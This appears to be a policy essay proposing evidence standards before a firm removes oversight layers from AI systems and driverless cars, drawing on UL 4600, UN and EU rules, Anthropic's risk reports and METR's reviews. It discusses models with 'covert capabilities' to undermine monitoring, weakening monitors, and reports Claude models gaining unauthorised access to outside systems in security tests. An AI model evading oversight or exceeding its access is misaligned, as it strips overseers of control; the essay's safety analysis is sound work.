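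The firm has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could choose one that the data happen to meet. The margin should also be smaller for more serious harms, since a firm can tolerate 5 more deleted drafts but not 5 more leaks of medical records.

Passing the test doesn't show what happens under other conditions. Average risk can stay within the margin even if risk in fog rises a lot, so a firm may need a separate margin for each condition it cares about. After an update, it would have to repeat the test or have good reason to think the change doesn't affect the failures the layer used to catch. The trial may also overstate the layer's value if people take fewer precautions because the layer is still running, or understate it if they take more because they know someone is watching.

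Small increases in harm can add up over repeated removals. A firm could remove five layers one at a time, comparing each new system with the previous one in a test that allows up to 5 more harmful actions per million. The final system could pass every test and still allow 25 more harmful actions per million than the original. The firm can prevent this by comparing each version with the original, provided it has kept the original in working order.

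## What evidence should be required before an AI oversight layer is removed?

Before a firm removes an oversight layer, it should have to show how much harm that layer alone prevents, and that the rest of the system can operate safely without it. Few existing rules require this. Most require an argument that the system is safe today, which a firm can make without mentioning a layer it has already removed.

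### Safety cases

The closest thing to a general rule is UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that the standard is built around the safety case, a structured argument like the one Aurora made for its driverless trucks. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that carmakers need it because older standards, which deal with failed parts and functional shortcomings, aren't enough for cars at Level 3 and above.

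A safety case makes a removal harder to overlook. UL Standards & Engagement reported an example from Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write UL 4600. A developer might argue that its car avoids pedestrians by steering around those it detects, or by stopping if it can't. Both actions depend on detecting the pedestrian in time. Removing a sensor weakens both, so the developer has to rework that part of the argument.

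But the reworked argument only has to show that the remaining sensors are good enough. A safety case doesn't inherently compare the car with an earlier one that had an extra sensor. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* notes that UL 4600 requires no particular technology. It adds that an assessment report states how far the developer met the standard, but not what the safety case contains. Outsiders therefore couldn't learn from the report what a removed layer used to catch. The standard's scope statement, reproduced by GlobalSpec, calls its requirements necessary but "possibly not sufficient".

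AI companies have begun to write similar arguments about their models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called the report the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models only within a specified scope. Stating such limits would also be useful when a firm argues for removing an oversight layer, because the firm would know when it needs a new argument.

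### The United Nations rules and the EU's oversight duty

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case and run an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life (UN News, 2026). They must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting once the cars are in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The January draft didn't set a single numerical pass mark (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

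These rules suit removals better than a one-off approval would, because a manufacturer that dropped a sensor in a car's third year would still face audits and reporting duties. It is less clear how much new evidence the manufacturer would have to provide. A working document from May 2026, indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, lists "system updates and thresholds" among the drafters' topics. The rules apply only to systems that do all of the driving, so they don't cover Teslas that a driver must supervise.

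Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, to a degree that matches the risk. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. A European version of Michigan's fraud-detection system would probably fall under this duty, because the Act's high-risk list includes decisions about public benefits.

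The EU's human oversight requirement for high-risk AI doesn't apply yet. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the obligations that lawmakers agreed to postpone. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services. For AI built into certain regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delays at 16 and 12 months, respectively.

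Once the duty applies, a provider that removes the human overseer from a high-risk system will probably need a new assessment, because the Act treats a change that affects compliance as a substantial modification. But Article 14 sets a minimum and places few limits on removing protection above it. A provider with two reviewers could usually drop to one, as long as one was still effective. Remote biometric identification is an exception, since the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match. Cars come under separate vehicle laws, and a general-purpose coding agent isn't on the high-risk list, so the duty wouldn't have applied directly to Tesla's radar or Claude Code's approval prompts even if it had been in force.

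### Company safety policies

Anthropic's safety policy has mostly covered when to add safeguards. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with the lighter set of safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. If a model needed the stronger set, Anthropic would assess it again to confirm that it didn't need even more.

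Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, relies more on publishing plans and risk reports. It has sections on governance and external review but no separate section on withdrawing a safeguard. The person who led the rewrite acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version moves away from hard commitments, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The critic Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

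Flexibility is useful because a firm that can never withdraw a safeguard will be slow to adopt one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. But it warns that other companies may use the change to justify weakening their own commitments, and it notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers. This helps address the self-reporting problem, but a review of overall risk won't necessarily examine each safeguard the company drops.

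### METR's review and the argument from limited capability

Anthropic's latest *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers models that existed by 15 July, including one that the company used only internally. Much of it is about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

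The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic report* describes how Anthropic estimates the risk from each kind of misalignment. The company multiplies how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely that harm is to get past the company's safeguards. For kinds of misalignment already seen in its models, the first factor is high, so the conclusion that the risk is low depends on the other two being low.

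According to the post, the most important claim in the report is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Several other claims depend on this one. Anthropic's staff count not having seen a certain kind of misconduct as evidence that it's rare, which makes sense only if the models couldn't have hidden it.

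Safety arguments, like machines, can have common-cause failures. Suppose three arguments for safety each have a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. If they share an assumption that has a 1 in 20 chance of being false, and all three are wrong whenever it is false, the chance is at least 1 in 20.

In October, METR's staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version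 made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact it, though METR says there were no redactions and that none of its conclusions changed.

A firm could easily justify removing a monitor by arguing that its model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Anthropic used the same reasoning, though not to propose removing a safeguard. Even if that argument is correct for the current model, it may be badly wrong for the next one.

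Suppose an AI agent attempts something harmful 20 times in a million actions but can complete only one attempt in 1,000. A monitor stops nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Removing it adds 0.018 harmful outcomes per million actions, or about one in every 56 million. If the next model attempts harm equally often but can complete half of its attempts, removing an equally effective monitor adds nine harmful outcomes per million actions, 500 times as many.

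If a firm removes an oversight layer because the AI system has limited capabilities, it should reconsider that decision before deploying a more capable model. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

The firm and its reviewers may also disagree about whether capability has grown enough to matter, and a threshold is much less useful if they haven't agreed in advance how to measure it. In November, after getting extensive access to non-public data, METR published a second review, which covered Anthropic's claims about AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

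If the firm waits too long to restore the layer, it may also be less effective by then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

### A proposed standard

The practices above and the Tesla, Uber and Boeing cases suggest seven requirements. In the table, "synthesis" marks a requirement drawn from those cases rather than from an existing rule or published proposal.

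| What the firm should do | Status |
|---|---|
| Name the hazards the layer covers | Established practice in safety engineering |
| Measure the layer's unique catches | Synthesis |
| Show that what remains can detect its own failure | Established practice for aircraft sensors, synthesis for AI monitors |
| Test what remains in the conditions where it is weakest | Established practice in aviation, synthesis for AI |
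| Remove the layer in reversible stages, with a preset trigger for restoring it | Stages are established practice in aviation; limiting an argument to models within a stated scope is a published proposal; automatic restoration is synthesis |
| Have someone outside the budget decision review the evidence | Established practice in aviation and nuclear power, published policy at Anthropic for its risk reports |
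| Keep reporting good enough to detect harm | Established practice, and part of the new United Nations rules |

The list of hazards must include those the layer prevents unintentionally. Uber's second operator was officially there to take notes but also kept the driver attentive, and Boeing's G-force condition had another purpose but also blocked false activations. A firm that considers only a layer's intended purpose will miss such benefits. Asking the people who work alongside the layer is an inexpensive way to find them.

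The problems that only this layer caught don't show what would happen if the remaining protection stopped working, so the firm also has to check that it would notice such a failure.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that come with released versions, which is normal for such tests because the testers want to see what a model can do. The main remaining protection was isolation from the internet. A setup error had connected the models to the internet, although the testers had told them they were in a simulation without access. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each test, and cancelled the test if it succeeded, could have caught the error.

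A protection can also fail to run at all. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on 133 million chats with contractors. Comparing the number of chats with the number the filters had checked would have exposed the gap on the first day.

Testing the remaining protection where it is weakest means testing it in the conditions most likely to defeat it, however rarely they occur. Cameras would be tested in fog and low sun, while an AI monitor might be tested on requests in which the user's permission is unclear.

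The firm should then remove the layer from a small part of its operation, keep the layer in working order, and write down what result would lead it to restore the layer. It makes sense to choose an early sign, such as a rise in missed test cases, so that the firm can act before someone dies.

Whoever reviews the removal needs the power to delay it and must not gain from the savings. At Uber, the department that wanted more cars on the road also judged whether one operator per car was enough. An internal safety team can review removals that carry minor risks if it doesn't report to the people who would gain from them.

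Reporting has to cover harm that the firm would otherwise never hear about. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records for security incidents, but missed records from some tests that also had internet access. It found them in August 2026 while gathering records to share with METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for the outside review had therefore helped before METR read the records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

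The amount of evidence required should depend on how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it, because applying all seven requirements to every small change would be wasteful.

| Possible harm | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible | An agent damages a disposable copy of a program | A short silent run, and a way to switch the layer back on |
| Serious but reversible | An agent corrupts a live database that has backups | Unique catches below a margin set in advance, tests in the worst conditions, and removal for a few users first |
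| Severe or irreversible | A car hits a pedestrian, or an agent publishes medical records | All seven requirements, with an outside reviewer who can refuse |

In the last row, the firm may find that no practical amount of data could rule out a rare disaster. It can then keep the layer, or remove it and limit what the system can do, for example by blocking an agent's access to medical records so that it can't publish them.

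### Two removals judged by the standard

Tesla's radar was a second channel, not an oversight layer, but the standard applies to both. It gives very different results for the radar and for Claude Code's approval prompts.

| Requirement | Tesla's radar | Claude Code's approval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards named | Tesla described radar's faults, not what it protected against | Broadly |
| Unique catches | Not published | Published, for commands that were clearly dangerous |
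| Remaining protection detects its own failure | Tesla added a warning system, which failed in crashes NHTSA reviewed | Only partly |
| Weakest conditions | A few clips of dust and snow | Several tests, with very different results |
| Reversible stages and trigger | Staged by model and region, hard to reverse in new cars, no published trigger | Staged and easy to reverse, no published trigger |
| Independent review | None known before the first deliveries | Some outside testing, but Anthropic made the decision |
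| Reporting | Often late and heavily redacted | Some rates of harm published |

On the public record, Tesla doesn't fully meet any of the seven. It deserves some credit for capping Autosteer's speed in the first cars without radar, and for changing its two best-selling models before the others. But a software update can't add radar to a car built without it, so Tesla needed strong evidence before the first deliveries.

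Tesla was in an unusually good position to get that evidence. If 100,000 existing Teslas with radar had each met one real hazard a month in fog or glare, together they would have met 30,000 in about nine days. If radar had detected none that the cameras missed, Tesla could have been 95% confident that radar alone detected fewer than one in 10,000 such hazards. People would have had to check the recordings to decide which hazards were real, but Tesla was already collecting clips in which the camera and radar disagreed.

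Tesla may have done something like this privately. Failing the standard means only that Tesla hasn't given anyone outside the company enough evidence to tell whether the cars became less safe.

Anthropic's evidence is much stronger. Of 1,053 dangerous commands in its experiment, the approval prompts stopped six that no other layer caught, or 0.6%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 1.2%. If an agent attempted 50 harmful commands per million and asked permission for every command, the prompts would make one such catch in about 3.5 million commands. At five seconds per prompt, that would take about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

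For ordinary programming, removing the prompts is a reasonable decision given those numbers. It's less clearly right when a single command could do irreversible damage worth more than two years of somebody's time, or when the danger depends on something only the user knows, a case the experiment didn't test. Keeping prompts only for irreversible commands would address both problems, and people would probably read a few prompts a day more carefully than 200.

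Anthropic's evidence is weakest on whether the classifier can detect its own failure. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, which protects against a classifier that blocks too much, but a classifier that had started to approve everything would never trigger this safeguard.

Anthropic could test the classifier each day with 300 planted dangerous commands that never run, and bring back the prompts if it stopped fewer than 80% of them. A classifier that normally stops 89% would almost never do that badly by chance.

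### Objections

One objection is that the standard burdens only firms that once had the layer. Volvo would have had to justify dropping lidar, while a carmaker that had never fitted it would not have to justify leaving it out. Worse, a firm that expects to face this test may not add the layer in the first place.

The objection is partly right. A regulator can reduce the unfairness by requiring every firm, whether or not it ever had the layer, to name the hazards its system faces and test the system where it is weakest. Only firms with the layer would have to count the problems that it alone caught, and they can do this fairly easily because the layer is already running. A regulator could also exempt layers that a firm is only trying out, so that an experiment doesn't create a permanent duty. Firms with the layer would still carry some extra burden.

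Another objection is that delaying the removal leads to more deaths if the system is already safer than people. Suppose that removing a layer raised Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, still far below the human rate of 3.77, but made its cars cheap enough that it could run more of them. If every robotaxi mile replaced a mile driven by a person, total injury crashes would fall as long as Waymo's mileage grew by more than about 4%.

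That is a strong argument for accepting a small loss of safety per mile, and a regulator could take it into account when setting the margin. But the calculation depends on the figure of 0.8, which Waymo can't know without measuring what the layer catches. If the true rate without the layer were 4, every extra mile would add injuries. Waymo can take these measurements without delaying the service, because the cars can keep carrying passengers with the layer in place. Keeping the layer does limit the service when the layer itself is scarce, as when Volvo's lidar supplier couldn't deliver. A firm could then start operating without it on the roads and in the weather where it matters least.

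The last objection is that an oversight layer provides no protection if everyone ignores it. If developers approve 97% of prompts, often without reading them, requiring a study before removing the prompts looks like bureaucracy.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people ignore a layer, because most commands are harmless. An ignored layer will catch very few problems that other layers miss, so it should quickly pass the test for removal. It may be worth removing sooner, because others may take fewer precautions if they believe somebody is checking. But the firm should first find out why people ignore it. Uber's few checks of its operator videos caught 18 people breaking the phone policy, so that layer needed to be used more rather than removed.
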